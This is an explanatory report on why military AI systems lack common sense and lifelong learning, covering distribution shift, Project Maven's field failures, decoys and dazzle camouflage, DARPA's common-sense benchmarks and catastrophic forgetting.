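# Common Sense, Lifelong Learning and Military Advantage in AI

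## Common sense and lifelong learning, and what armed forces lack without them

People show common sense and lifelong learning from early childhood, but artificial intelligence (AI) systems have long lacked both. Common sense is the background understanding of objects, places, people and everyday facts that nearly everyone shares. Lifelong learning, also called continual learning, means continuing to learn during use and adding skills without losing old ones. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's agency for high-risk research, has run a programme on each. *Lifelong Learning Machines*, DARPA's summary of one of them, gives the military reason for the work: AI systems handle only the tasks their makers prepared them for, while armed forces work in unpredictable situations and have to adapt quickly.

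### How a model learns, and when it stops

Most AI systems today are models, programs whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights. Training on data determines these weights, and nobody writes the model's rules by hand. To build a model that identifies vehicles in aerial photographs, for example, engineers collect thousands of photographs, and people label each one as tank, truck, bus or no vehicle. The model starts with random weights and guesses a label for each photograph. A training procedure measures the error, calculates which way to move each weight to reduce it, and adjusts the weights slightly. After many rounds, the guesses mostly match the labels.

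The engineers then test the model on photographs they held back from training. If it scores well enough, they freeze the weights and deploy the model, that is, use it on real tasks. In most systems, the weights stay the same throughout deployment, from the first mission to the hundredth.

The training pictures and their labels come from some probability distribution P(x, y), which describes how often each kind of picture x turns up with each correct label y. A good score on held-back pictures from P is evidence about how the system will do on further pictures from P, but it may mean very little if the pictures in use come from a different distribution. This difference between training conditions and conditions of use is called distribution shift. Engineers fear that the system will be brittle, meaning that it will fail sharply under a change that a person would handle easily.

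Shift comes in several forms, and *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) and *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) define the main ones in much the same way:

- In covariate shift, the inputs P(x) change while the right answer for any given input, P(y|x), stays put. A truck in fog is still a truck.
- In label shift, the base rates P(y) change while each class looks as it did before. Tanks were one vehicle in a hundred and are now one in five.
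- In concept shift, the right answer for the same input changes. The white vans that used to carry bread now carry ammunition.
- In adversarial shift, somebody chooses the inputs in order to cause errors.

The last form overlaps with the others, since an enemy who paints his trucks deliberately causes a covariate shift. It is worth naming separately because, unlike a shift caused by bad weather, it does not end when the weather improves.

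### A drone in winter

Suppose an army buys a small attack drone that uses a model to recognize vehicles in its camera feed. The model was trained on images taken in clear summer weather. An operator watches the video over a radio link and can overrule the model. The example is hypothetical, but most of the drone's problems resemble ones seen in Ukraine.

When it snows in December, trucks that used to appear as dark boxes on brown earth become pale lumps with dark patches, and the detection model misses most of them. A conscript who had never seen a truck under snow would still find it, because he knows that snow covers things without changing what they are and that wheel tracks lead to wheels. The model has only a statistical link between certain shapes and colours and the label "truck". The first miss is a failure of common sense. The model misses the same trucks the next morning because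 it lacks lifelong learning, so nothing that happened on the first day changed its weights.

When an enemy jams a drone's radio link, the drone loses the operator who had been supplying the common sense its model lacked, and headquarters can no longer send it new model weights. Its image recognition is unaffected. Russia has probably already fielded a drone that works under these conditions. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that Ukrainian analysts found no parts for operator control in intercepted V2U drones, but did find enough onboard computing to run recognition software.

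Finally the enemy parks a dozen plywood trucks in a field. No tracks lead to them, their engines are cold, and nobody has gone near them for three days. A person would wonder why anyone leaves a convoy in the open like that. The model scores each shape separately and rates them all as excellent trucks. An ordinary classifier shares out 100 per cent of its confidence among the labels it has, and none of those labels stands for "this scene makes no sense". The drone dives and destroys itself on plywood. Tomorrow another drone with the same weights will do the same. (For a weapon that dies in use, lifelong learning has to mean that the lesson reaches the other drones, through a surviving observer or a recording.)

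A machine lacks common sense if it fails where a person with no special experience would have been right at first sight. It lacks lifelong learning if it keeps failing where a person would have been right after one or two bad experiences. Many failures, including the snow example, show that both are missing. A good inflatable tank with a heater inside mainly tests lifelong learning. It fools people too, so common sense might not have prevented the first wasted missile, but a crew that sees the "tank" sag instead of burn will look harder at the next one.

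Some failures are not caused by a lack of common sense or lifelong learning. In The Star's *No winter lull in the age of drone warfare* (2026), a Ukrainian drone sergeant said that snow affected his teams "a lot". Snowfall can ground small drones entirely, and better software would not fix that.

### What happened to Project Maven

The US military has met the same problem at full scale. In 2017 the Pentagon began Project Maven, which uses algorithms to find objects in drone video. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a history of the project, told The Wire China how the algorithms performed in new places. Once they had become good enough over desert, the military tried them in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was green, and accuracy fell to 30 per cent or lower. In Ukraine in 2022 they could not recognise tanks, or tell a working tank from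 one whose turret had blown off, and they failed on objects in snow. Detection scores had dropped to between 10 and 30 per cent, and began to recover after the Americans gathered satellite images of the Russian column on the road to Kyiv and had the companies retrain the algorithms.

Manson's accounts differ on how long this took. "That took time", she told The Wire China, but in the podcast *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), she describes retraining overnight during the same weeks. Both may be true if one round of training takes a night and the whole repair takes many rounds. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, Kraus (2026) reports that by May 2022, about three months after the invasion, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps had resolved some early technical difficulties and, with Maven's help, was frequently passing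 the locations of potential targets to Ukrainian forces.

Maven still identified tanks less accurately than soldiers did, according to Bloomberg figures cited in *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields* (York, 2024). Soldiers were correct 84 per cent of the time and Maven about 60 per cent, falling to 30 per cent in snow. The figures are more than two years old and include no separate score for soldiers in snowy conditions, so they don't show how much further Maven's accuracy fell than a person's would.

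Maven was still useful, and its software now serves every US combatant command. But its brittleness took up time and staff, because somebody had to notice the failure, find new pictures, label them and retrain the model. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* builds its diagnosis on this reliance on people. A person watches the dashboard for covariate shift, retrains after label shift, spots the pattern in concept drift and analyses the attack. The paper therefore calls brittleness "the structural consequence of locating the adaptation mechanism outside the system". This seems to explain failures on the second day of snow better than failures on the first. The conscript who finds the snow-covered truck on the first day is using what he already knew and has not yet adapted to anything. A machine that only learned faster would still have missed the truck once.

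### Why war is a hard setting

Shift troubles civilian AI too. Armed forces have it worse for two reasons.

Armed forces have little data of the right kind. In *Continual Field-Adaptive Models (CFAMs) for Post-Deployment Physical AI*, a paper led by the company Skylark Labs, Singh, Pancholi and colleagues (2026) list the obstacles for robots in dangerous work. The places are hazardous to instrument, access is restricted, and much of what the machines record is secret, so engineers may have a handful of demonstrations where a commercial robot maker has thousands of hours. The robot must also run on whatever computer it carries, often with no link to a data centre. Even an army with plenty of recordings may be unable to use them. Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team had access to several years of drone video that it could not integrate with current systems. She also said that the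 first labellers, volunteers from the services, were inconsistent, and some were so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the images. The most valuable images, of the enemy's equipment where it will be used, may not exist until the fighting starts.

The other reason is that an enemy gains by being unfamiliar. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells a story from Paul Scharre, a writer on military technology, about a DARPA system for detecting people. For six days Marines walked about in front of the sensor to provide training data. On the seventh, eight of them tried to reach it undetected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of himself. The detector had learned what a walking person looks like, but any human sentry would have been suspicious of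 a cardboard box that giggled. The evidence is an official's recollection of a single day, and Scharre warned that it was no guide to what AI could do in 2023, let alone now. It does show how little effort it can take to find a blind spot.

Russia is now conducting that search in earnest. In mid-2026 its army began to paint trucks with white stripes and swirls. Todd Humphreys, an engineer quoted in UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), says that the paint pushes the vehicles "out of distribution". He adds that any one pattern works only briefly, because the other side retrains its classifier on thousands of images of striped trucks, the painters change the pattern, and the cycle repeats. Russian crews had earlier laid old tyres on the wings of parked bombers to confuse image-matching weapons.

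It is unclear whether the paint works. Newdick (2026) points out in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* that a striped truck is far more conspicuous to a human eye, that the paint may not affect infrared sensors, and that a drone could learn to target the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. According to an expert comment in RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), the paint's effectiveness depends on the quality of the sensors and algorithms and on how they combine with thermal cameras. UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) reports that remote operators still fly most of the drones. Stripes don't fool an operator, so the paint would be more useful if fewer drones had operators.

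An enemy who looks for blind spots also undermines the usual way of deciding whether a weapon is ready. Mechanical systems mostly fail in predictable and repeatable ways, as *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) observes, whereas an AI model may pass its tests in one scenario and falter in another, and it is hard to tell beforehand where its competence ends. A commander can plan around a radar with a known range, but can hardly plan around a classifier whose limits the enemy may discover first.

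### Two abilities, each of which helps the other

The striped truck also shows how the two abilities differ. A system with common sense would recognize the truck under any pattern, because it has wheels and drives along a supply road with other trucks, and paint does not turn a truck into something else. A system with lifelong learning would learn to recognize this pattern after a few encounters, and the next one after a few more.

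A machine can have common sense without lifelong learning, or the reverse. A chatbot with fixed weights may answer everyday questions sensibly, but its weights retain nothing from the conversation. The robots of Singh and colleagues store new skills on the device while they work, and in the company's own tests this raised their success rate from 74.0 to 87.9 per cent on a stream of varied tasks. But the method captures only situations close to a skill that the robot already has. The paper leaves truly unfamiliar situations, where a robot would need common sense, outside its scope.

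Still, each ability makes the other more useful. According to DARPA's *Machine Common Sense*, the summary of the agency's other programme, a lack of common sense prevents systems from behaving reasonably in unforeseen situations and from learning from new experiences. Common sense matters for learning because one event supports many lessons. After the strike on the plywood convoy, a model might learn that trucks that leave no tyre tracks are suspect, that trucks in fields are never real, or that trucks in groups of twelve are harmless. The data fit all three, and the model needs background knowledge of how trucks and soldiers behave to pick out the sensible one. Learning in turn supplies local common sense, such as the fact that farmers in this valley leave their tractors out all night. One strand of the DARPA programme tried to build common sense itself from experience, as a child does.

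### From the battlefield to the case for a race

Governments hope AI will help them beyond the single encounters discussed so far. Military writers separate three levels of war. At the tactical level, units fight engagements. At the operational level, commanders plan campaigns and major operations that link those engagements to larger objectives. At the strategic level, governments decide what the fighting is for and combine armed force with their other means of power. The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Defence Doctrine* adds that the levels blur in practice, and that political need sometimes leads strategists to direct single tactical actions.

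The argument for racing to build these abilities has to climb from the lowest level to the highest. It makes four claims:

1. The two abilities are attainable, in a form that works on military equipment and within a useful time.
2. They help in battle. A force that has them gains a tactical advantage, meaning a better chance of winning particular engagements.
3. The help adds up to a strategic advantage, a lasting gain in what a state can achieve or prevent against its rivals.
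4. The advantage justifies racing: speeding up development or fielding in order to be ahead of a rival, and accepting more risk to do so.

Each claim depends on the ones before it but doesn't follow from them. Drones that ignore decoys might win many engagements without changing the course of the war, if the enemy soon has them too or if the outcome depends on something other than destroyed trucks. Jon Bateman, who worked at the Pentagon in Maven's early years, makes a related point in his conversation with Manson, that the Pentagon has mistaken body counts for progress in past wars. The first three claims are predictions that tests and wars can confirm or refute, but the fourth is a judgement about a choice. It depends on how rivals respond, what goes wrong when a government hurries, and what it could have had by going more slowly.

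## What common sense in a machine means and how it is tested

The argument for racing starts from the claim that machines can acquire common sense in a usable form. Checking that claim requires a testable definition of common sense. For its Machine Common Sense programme, DARPA took one from Wikipedia, which defines common sense as the basic ability to perceive, understand and judge things as nearly all people do, an ability that can be expected of nearly everyone without debate. *Machine Common Sense (MCS)* (2018), DARPA's call for research bids, lists three ingredients: intuitive physics (a general understanding of how the physical world works), intuitive psychology (a basic understanding of why people do what they do), and facts that an average adult knows.

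People rarely put common sense into words. Someone who hears "I saw the Grand Canyon flying to New York", one of DARPA's examples, understands that the speaker was in an aeroplane without stopping to think that canyons can't fly. Engineers who want to give a machine common sense therefore have no comprehensive written source to draw on.

### What common sense is not

Factual knowledge includes many things that only specialists know, such as that a T-72 tank weighs more than 40 tonnes. It is common sense that a tank may break through the ice on a pond, and a person can see this without knowing the tank's weight. The two kinds of knowledge overlap in everyday facts, such as that trucks need fuel.

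Common sense covers what people find easy. Hard reasoning, such as a mathematical proof, takes long chains of steps that most people give up on. A machine can be good at one and bad at the other, so a correct proof is poor evidence that the machine would identify a ball rolling through a brick as impossible.

Situational awareness, in military usage, is knowledge of what is going on around you now: where the units are, what they are doing and what they will probably do next. It concerns particulars, while common sense is general. An officer whose radio dies loses situational awareness and keeps his common sense. The drone in the plywood example had the reverse problem, since it had located all twelve "trucks" exactly. (AI safety researchers use the same phrase for something else, a model's knowledge about itself, such as whether it is being tested.)

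The definition also supplies a check on the tests. If ordinary people do badly on one, it measures something other than common sense.

### A child and a librarian

In DARPA's October 2018 announcement, *Teaching Machines Common Sense Reasoning*, Dave Gunning, the programme's first manager, called the absence of common sense "perhaps the most significant barrier" between narrow AI and more general AI. C4ISRNET, a military technology news site, puts the programme's cost at $70 million. Researchers had been trying since the early days of AI to write common sense down as logical rules. In its solicitation, DARPA judged that black-or-white symbols never quite matched human concepts, and it asked for two other strategies.

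One of DARPA's aims was to build a system that learns from experience, as a child does. After four years, its models of objects, places and agents (anything that acts to reach a goal, such as a person) were to have the abilities of an 18-month-old. DARPA chose infants because developmental psychologists had spent decades charting which abilities appear at which age, which provided a list of milestones. A separate team would test the models every six months at rising levels of difficulty. At the lowest level, the model watches a scene and has to register when something impossible happens. At the next, it has to learn the properties of a new object, agent or place, and at the highest it has to solve a problem. The teams building the system could give it knowledge beforehand or have it learn everything from scratch.

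The other strategy was to build a system that learns by reading the Web, "like a research librarian", and answers questions with the general knowledge of an average American adult in 2018. The Allen Institute for AI supplied five sets of questions, covering what happens next in a described event, what happens next in a pictured event, the most likely explanation for some observations, how to handle everyday objects, and social behaviour.

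DARPA set numerical targets for both strands. Systems in the infant strand were to match children on 30 per cent of the prediction milestones after one year, and on 80 per cent of those and 50 per cent of the problem-solving milestones after four. Systems in the Web strand were to answer half the questions in every set correctly after one year and 80 per cent after four. DARPA said it did not intend to use these targets as the main reason for dropping a team.

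### One test, step by step

Infants cannot answer questions, so psychologists measure how long they look at events. Infants tend to look longer at an event that contradicts what they expected. In the violation-of-expectation method, experimenters show an infant a possible and an impossible event and compare the looking times. In a well-known 1998 study, infants of five and nine months watched a hand reach repeatedly for a ball on the left, ignoring a bear on the right. The experimenter then swapped the toys. The infants looked longer when the hand reached left, for the bear, than when it reached right, for the ball. They had apparently taken the ball, rather than its location, to be the goal.

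Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021), in *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, turned studies of this kind into tests that infants and machines can both take. DARPA's programme paid for the work. Their version of the ball and the bear runs as follows:

1. The viewer watches eight short silent clips of a small world seen from above. A simple shape, the agent, starts from the same point each time and moves to one of two objects, which stays in roughly the same place.
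2. The two objects change places.
3. The viewer sees two endings. In the expected one, the agent takes a new path to its old favourite. In the unexpected one, it takes the old path and arrives at the other object.
4. The experimenters measure surprise. For an infant, this is seconds of looking. A machine predicts each next step of the video, and they record its error e(t) at every step t. Its surprise at the whole video is the largest of these errors, S = max e(t).
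5. The machine gets the pair right if S(unexpected) is greater than S(expected). Guessing would give 50 per cent.

In this design, the unexpected ending looks more like the eight clips because the path is the same, so a machine that only tracks visual resemblance will score below chance. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, a 2025 opinion paper, states the assumption behind scores like S, which is that a model whose predictions capture how the world works should predict plausible videos better than implausible ones. The assumption is reasonable but incomplete, since a video can also be hard to predict because it is cluttered. Using pairs of videos that are identical except for the crucial event reduces that problem.

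### Infants against machines

Gandhi and colleagues tested three neural networks, first training them on background clips set in the same simple world. The full set had 28,000 episodes, a fifth of them held back to check the training. On the test above, the networks scored 26, 48 and 48 per cent. The lowest-scoring network had learned to predict the agent's favourite place. The other two tended to predict that the agent would go to the nearer object, whatever it had done the eight times before. All three scored about 99 per cent on a test of whether an agent takes the efficient route, so they had learned about routes but very little about what it means for an agent to want something.

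Two years later Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023), in *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, gave the same tasks to 11-month-old babies over Zoom, while the parents kept their eyes closed to avoid giving hints. The main experiment had 58 infants and 288 sessions on six tasks. The infants showed the predicted surprise on two. They looked longer when the agent went for the wrong object (p = 0.049, just within the usual threshold) and when an agent that had been moving efficiently took a needless detour (p = 0.008). An earlier experiment with 26 infants also found both effects.

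On the other four tasks the infants showed no reliable difference. For instance, they did not look longer when an agent fetched a key it no longer needed. Stojnić and colleagues suggest that the infants did not understand the key because they had never handled one like it.

The networks' patterns of surprise were very little like the infants'. Their root mean squared errors relative to the infants were 0.30, 0.32 and 0.49, where lower is closer. A hypothetical machine that registered no surprise at anything scored 0.14.

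That is a bad result for the networks, though they were small and used a design from 2018. It is also awkward for DARPA's goal of matching an infant, because a machine that shows no reaction on the key task meets that goal, while one that passes exceeds it. The machine and infant results are also different kinds of evidence, since the machines' percentages measure how many pairs they got right and the infants' looking times show an average difference across a group. Adult performance would have been a clearer standard for anything an army might buy.

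The solicitation allowed teams to build in knowledge, and *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) did so with a probabilistic model that represents agents explicitly. This avoids much of what makes the test hard for a neural network. Stojnić and colleagues caution that such models do not easily apply to video, which has no labels saying which shapes are agents.

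### What the robots showed

By 2022 DARPA was presenting its results mainly through robots. DARPA (2022), published that June, describes a four-legged robot at the University of California, Berkeley, that adjusted to changing ground. At Oregon State University, a two-legged robot called Cassie learned to carry shifting loads, such as sloshing liquid. It walked on a treadmill for several minutes with four kinds of load, whereas without the training it had fallen at once. Using a learning algorithm developed by a University of Utah team, robots with multi-fingered hands grasped unfamiliar objects more than 93 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for existing methods. All the robots learned in simulation and then worked in the real world.

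These are advances in robotics, but it's doubtful that they are advances in common sense. The Berkeley robot climbed slippery, leaf-covered steps with no camera. It could not see the wet leaves, so it could not expect them to be slippery, and it reacted when its feet slid. People also react to a slip by reflex, but they use common sense when they slow down beforehand. DARPA's account does not give the number of trials behind the 93 per cent figure, or a score against the infant milestones. Howard Shrobe, who managed the programme by then, told C4ISRNET that it was "tricky to really measure how much the systems understand" and that raw performance might not be enough. He hoped for robots that would start with the common sense everybody has, read the instructions, perhaps watch a demonstration, and do the job.

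### Where models stand in 2025 and 2026

Newer tests of physical common sense keep the infant method but use more realistic scenes. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,416 videos made with a video-game engine and grouped in sets of four. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path, with or without a brick obstacle in the way, and either carries straight on or changes course. Carrying straight on is possible only without the obstacle, so a model cannot pass by learning that one kind of motion looks odd. The videos test models on four principles: objects persist when hidden, keep their shape, move continuously and stay solid.

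People judged 96 per cent of the main set correctly, and guessing would give 50. The best model, a video predictor from Meta called V-JEPA 2, reached 57.5 per cent, and the best chatbot-style model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 55.6. Even these scores were each model's best run out of several. An earlier V-JEPA model scored 98 per cent on the original, simpler IntPhys test but only 54 on the new one, so the first score was a poor measure of common sense.

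*WorldBench* (January 2026) found much the same with written questions about physical scenes. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored just under 50 per cent, only slightly better than chance.

Later systems do better. In *PhySimCode* (2026), models watch a video of a physical event and write a program that reproduces it. Four frontier models of 2026, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, did far better than the ten older models in the main experiment, although they were tested on only ten hand-picked examples. The best evidence comes from *The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which uses pairs of nearly identical pictures with opposite outcomes, such as a box a few millimetres short of tipping off a table and the same box a few millimetres past the tipping point. A model has to get both pictures right, so random guessing scores 25 per cent.

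The researchers first tested 11 models that generate video of what happens next. The best averaged 18.3 per cent. These models mostly produced the same future for both pictures, which guarantees at least one error per pair. The researchers then gave Gemini 4 Argon the same pictures and let it answer in words. It solved 87 per cent of the pairs showing real-world scenes, against 31 per cent for the best video model. When given the right outcome in advance, that video model reached 74 per cent over all the pairs, so it could often generate the right future but had failed to predict it.

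Argon's errors were mostly near the tipping point. In simulated scenes, it was correct 38 per cent of the time right beside that point, and its accuracy passed 90 per cent only at eleven steps away. When the researchers let Argon write code to measure the picture, it made three errors in 480 frames. Failing to judge a millimetre by eye is weak evidence of a lack of common sense, since people also use a ruler for that. The video models, however, did fail at common sense when they gave the same answer for a box well on the table and a box well off it. Luo and colleagues mostly work at Google DeepMind, which makes Argon, and most of their real-world pictures are edited photographs or staged stills.

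The claim that machines cannot interpret simple physical scenes was fair in 2025, but it no longer holds for the best systems that answer in words. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the 56 per cent and 87 per cent figures come from different tests. Neither test measures whether a system understands what people want.

### Did reading the Web win?

In October 2018, the month DARPA announced the programme, Google researchers published BERT, a language model trained on text. It chose the right ending 86 per cent of the time on the first of the Web strand's five question sets, where a human expert scored 85 and DARPA's target for the fourth year was 80. In 2019 the people who had written the questions made a harder version, on which BERT got fewer than half right and people about 95 per cent. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 also scored 95 per cent on the harder version.

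The strand is obsolete as a plan for building a repository of common sense, because general language models learned everyday facts as a side effect of training on enormous amounts of text, and nobody had to collect those facts separately. The strand's teams seem to have drawn a similar conclusion, since by 2022, according to DARPA, they were building a knowledge base of machine-written entries.

The Web strand ended without settling whether a machine can learn common sense by reading. Test questions and their answers circulate on the Web, so some of a high score may come from memory. Answering multiple-choice questions is also easier than noticing unprompted that something is wrong. But the strand's idea that a machine could learn a good deal about the physical world by reading looks better in 2026 than it did in 2018. In the Flip Test, models trained to predict video, which are closer to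 DARPA's idea of a machine that learns by watching, as a child does, did much worse than a model trained on text and images together.

### What DARPA wanted it for

The solicitation names four uses for a common-sense service that other AI systems could call on:

- **Sensemaking.** A system that interprets sensor data gets help in understanding the scene.
- **Checking reasonableness.** The service watches another system's actions and decisions, and objects to absurd ones, above all in new situations.
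- **Working with people.** Human instructions leave most things out, and a machine needs the same background in order to fill the gaps.
- **Transfer.** A system that already has general knowledge can learn a new field without huge amounts of special training.

Each use of common sense needs a different test. Tests of physical reasoning, such as IntPhys 2, are relevant to sensemaking, and tests of reasoning about goals, such as the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, are relevant to working with people. Transfer needs a test like DARPA's middle level, where the machine has to learn about a new object.

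Checking reasonableness looks like the easiest to test, because spotting the impossible video is the same job. The arithmetic is less kind. Suppose a checker is as good as people are on IntPhys 2, catching 96 per cent of absurd scenes and wrongly objecting to 4 per cent of sound ones. In the benchmark half the videos are impossible, so 96 per cent of its objections are right. Now suppose that in the field one scene in 1,000 is absurd. The share of its objections that are right becomes

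0.96 × 0.001 / (0.96 × 0.001 + 0.04 × 0.999) ≈ 0.023,

or about one in 43. If an objection merely makes a drone take a second look, that may be a fair price. If it cancels the mission, crews will switch the checker off.

### The cardboard box

The Marines evaded DARPA's detector during work on Squad X, a programme meant to improve a squad's situational awareness. According to Task & Purpose, any Marine who touched the robot undetected would win. The Marines' tricks look similar but test different things.

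A somersaulting Marine is still visibly a person, so a detector trained on more varied pictures would find him without needing common sense. The Marines under the box were out of sight, so better recognition of people would not have helped. An observer could still infer that somebody was moving the box, because boxes don't cross open ground by themselves. The solicitation describes this knowledge, that things in a scene change only if an agent acts on them, as part of what infants acquire.

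A low score on a test of that knowledge would have been a good warning, because a model that cannot tell whether a hidden object still exists should not be used as a guard. A high score would be much weaker evidence of success, because the score is only the fraction of test scenes the system gets right. The Marines needed just one scene that the system would get wrong, and they had a day to look for it instead of drawing scenes at random from the benchmark. A system that scores 99 per cent may still fail on thousands of scenes, and the score does not measure how hard those scenes are to find.

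The detector also only had to determine whether an object was a person. A 2026 model like Argon would probably recognize that a walking box is strange, but this is a guess based on its answers about tables and boxes. It assumes that the model runs on the squad's robot and that someone thinks to ask about the box.

### Five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a Soviet early-warning bunker near Moscow when the satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He was right, and the likely cause was sunlight reflected from high clouds. In later interviews he said that he expected an American first strike to involve far more than five missiles, that he did not trust the new satellite system, and that ground radar had picked up nothing.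 He also said that he had put the odds of a false alarm at only about even.

His reasoning fits a simple formula. After a warning of five missiles, the odds of an attack against a fault are

P(attack) / P(fault) × P(five | attack) / P(five | fault).

The first ratio is small because new equipment malfunctions much more often than nuclear war breaks out. The second is small because a government that starts a nuclear war wants to destroy the other side's missiles before they can be launched, and five warheads are too few to do that. The second step uses intuitive psychology. We expect agents to pursue their goals efficiently, so an absurdly inefficient act probably has another explanation. The 11-month-olds showed an early form of this expectation when a detour surprised them.

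Much of the rest was expert knowledge and situational awareness, not common sense. Petrov knew how a first strike would probably look, how recently the satellites had entered service and what the radars showed. By DARPA's definition, the judgement as a whole wasn't common sense either, because one could not have expected nearly everyone to make it. Petrov thought that colleagues with a purely military training would have passed the alarm on. That would not have been foolish, since a strike aimed at the Soviet leadership could have opened with a handful of missiles.

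None of the scores discussed here would predict how a machine would do in Petrov's position. The networks that scored 99 per cent on efficient routes had learned to expect short paths, and two of the three did little or no better than chance when they had to allow for an agent that had behaved irrationally from the start. Putting Petrov's case to a modern chatbot would not test its judgment, because the story is all over its training text and it would recognize the right answer. A fair test would need warnings that nobody has written about, judged by both the machine and many officers. The officers would probably disagree, leaving no agreed answer to compare with the machine's.

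## What it means for a machine to keep learning

The satellite system that misled Petrov could not learn from its mistake, so engineers had to find the fault and correct it. Lifelong learning would let the machine do part of that work. The argument for racing depends on lifelong learning as much as on common sense.

*A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* (Baker, New and colleagues, 2023), the main evaluation of DARPA's lifelong learning programme, sets three conditions for a lifelong learner: it keeps learning from a changing stream of tasks, some new and some familiar; what it learns on one task helps it, on average, with others; and it can continue indefinitely with limited memory and computing. An army could keep a model up to date by storing every image it has ever collected and training a new model on all of them each month, but this would fail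 the third condition because the storage and computing needed would keep growing.

### Four things that go by the same name

People use "continual learning" for at least four arrangements. Suppose a machine misses its first striped truck on Monday and recognizes one on Tuesday. Something carried the lesson over, and it could have been any of these:

- In learning during use, the machine works out its error from what it has just seen and adjusts its own weights on the spot.
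- In scheduled retraining, engineers collect the failures, retrain the model elsewhere and send out a new version.
- In adaptation from context, the weights stay as they are. A large language model bases each answer on the text and pictures currently in front of it, its context, so three labelled photographs of striped trucks may be enough for it to label a fourth. When the session ends, the lesson is gone.
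- In note-keeping, software around the model saves records in a database and puts the relevant ones back into the context later.

| | Do the weights change? | Does the lesson survive a restart? | Does it need engineers each time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning during use | Yes | Yes | No |
| Scheduled retraining | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adaptation from context | No | No | No |
| Note-keeping | No | Yes | No |

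Project Maven depended on scheduled retraining. HRL Laboratories, a research company, showed the same retraining cycle for a self-driving car in its slides for DARPA's *New Opportunities for Lifelong Learning Machines* (2021). Each time the car encounters something unexpected, engineers have to check that the retrained model can still do everything it could before, and the update reaches the car "several weeks later". HRL labeled this arrangement "unacceptable".

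Some methods don't fit neatly into the table. In-place test-time training adjusts a model's weights for each input and then resets them, so it is adaptation but not lifelong learning. A drone might save a note of the plywood convoy's coordinates, but that note records only a fact about one field. The drone will avoid that field and attack the same plywood in the next valley. To count as lifelong learning, a record has to add a skill, and AI researchers still disagree about whether notes can do that in general.

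### Catastrophic forgetting

A deployed model can be trained further with the same procedure that built it, but learning a new task can damage its old skills. The same weights serve every task, and training on the new one counts only the error on the new examples, so it does not account for that damage. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) describes how abruptly the old knowledge can be lost. Psychologists had reported this effect, called catastrophic forgetting, in small networks in 1989.

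Researchers measure forgetting by testing a model on an old task after training it on a new one. In a hypothetical example, a model trained to recognize vehicles in summer scores 90 on that task. Engineers then train it only on vehicles in snow, and its summer score falls to 45. If they mix old summer pictures into the snow training, the summer score falls only to 85.

Write R(i, j) for the score on task j after the model has trained on i tasks. Backward transfer is the change that later training makes to an earlier task:

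R(2, A) − R(1, A) = 45 − 90 = −45,

or 85 − 90 = −5 with the old pictures mixed in. A negative value is forgetting. Forward transfer is the help that earlier training gives to a task the model has not yet trained on. If the untrained model scored 20 on B, and the model trained only on A scores 35 on B, then forward transfer is

R(1, B) − R(0, B) = 35 − 20 = 15.

With more than two tasks, researchers average these differences. The formulas come from *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026). Baker and colleagues divide instead of subtracting, so 1 means no change. For example, 45/90 gives 0.5, 85/90 gives 0.94, and 35/20 gives 1.75. Ratios are misleading when the starting score is small. A rise from 2 to 17 is 15 points, the same as a rise from 20 to 35, but its ratio is 8.5 instead of 1.75.

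A forgetting score is not enough by itself, as the same case shows once the final scores on B are filled in (these are invented too):

| | Final score on A | Final score on B | Backward transfer | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights frozen after A | 90 | 35 | 0 | 62.5 |
| Trained on B alone | 45 | 88 | −45 | 66.5 |
| Trained on B with old pictures mixed in | 85 | 86 | −5 | 85.5 |

The frozen model forgets nothing, but it has the worst average performance because its weights do not change and it cannot gain new skills. A model that changes its weights freely learns fast but loses skills it already had. Researchers call this conflict the stability–plasticity dilemma.

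### How to limit forgetting

The simplest remedy is replay, in which engineers save a sample of the old examples and mix some into every batch of new ones. Any change that damages the old skill then increases the training error, so the training procedure avoids it. Replay works well, but Kirkpatrick and colleagues object that the store has to grow with the number of tasks. If a drone carried the stored examples, an enemy who shot it down could also recover them. Some systems instead use a second model to generate imitations of the old examples, which saves storage if the imitations are good enough.

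Kirkpatrick and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, proposed a penalty on changes to important weights. They called it elastic weight consolidation. While the model learns task B, training minimizes

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*_A,ᵢ)²

θ stands for all the weights and θᵢ for one of them. L_B(θ) is the ordinary error on task B. θ*_A,ᵢ is the weight's value after the model learned task A. Fᵢ measures how much task A depends on that weight, and λ sets how much the old task matters compared with the new one. The sum runs over every weight. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that pulls each weight back to its old value, with stiffer springs on the weights that matter more to task A.

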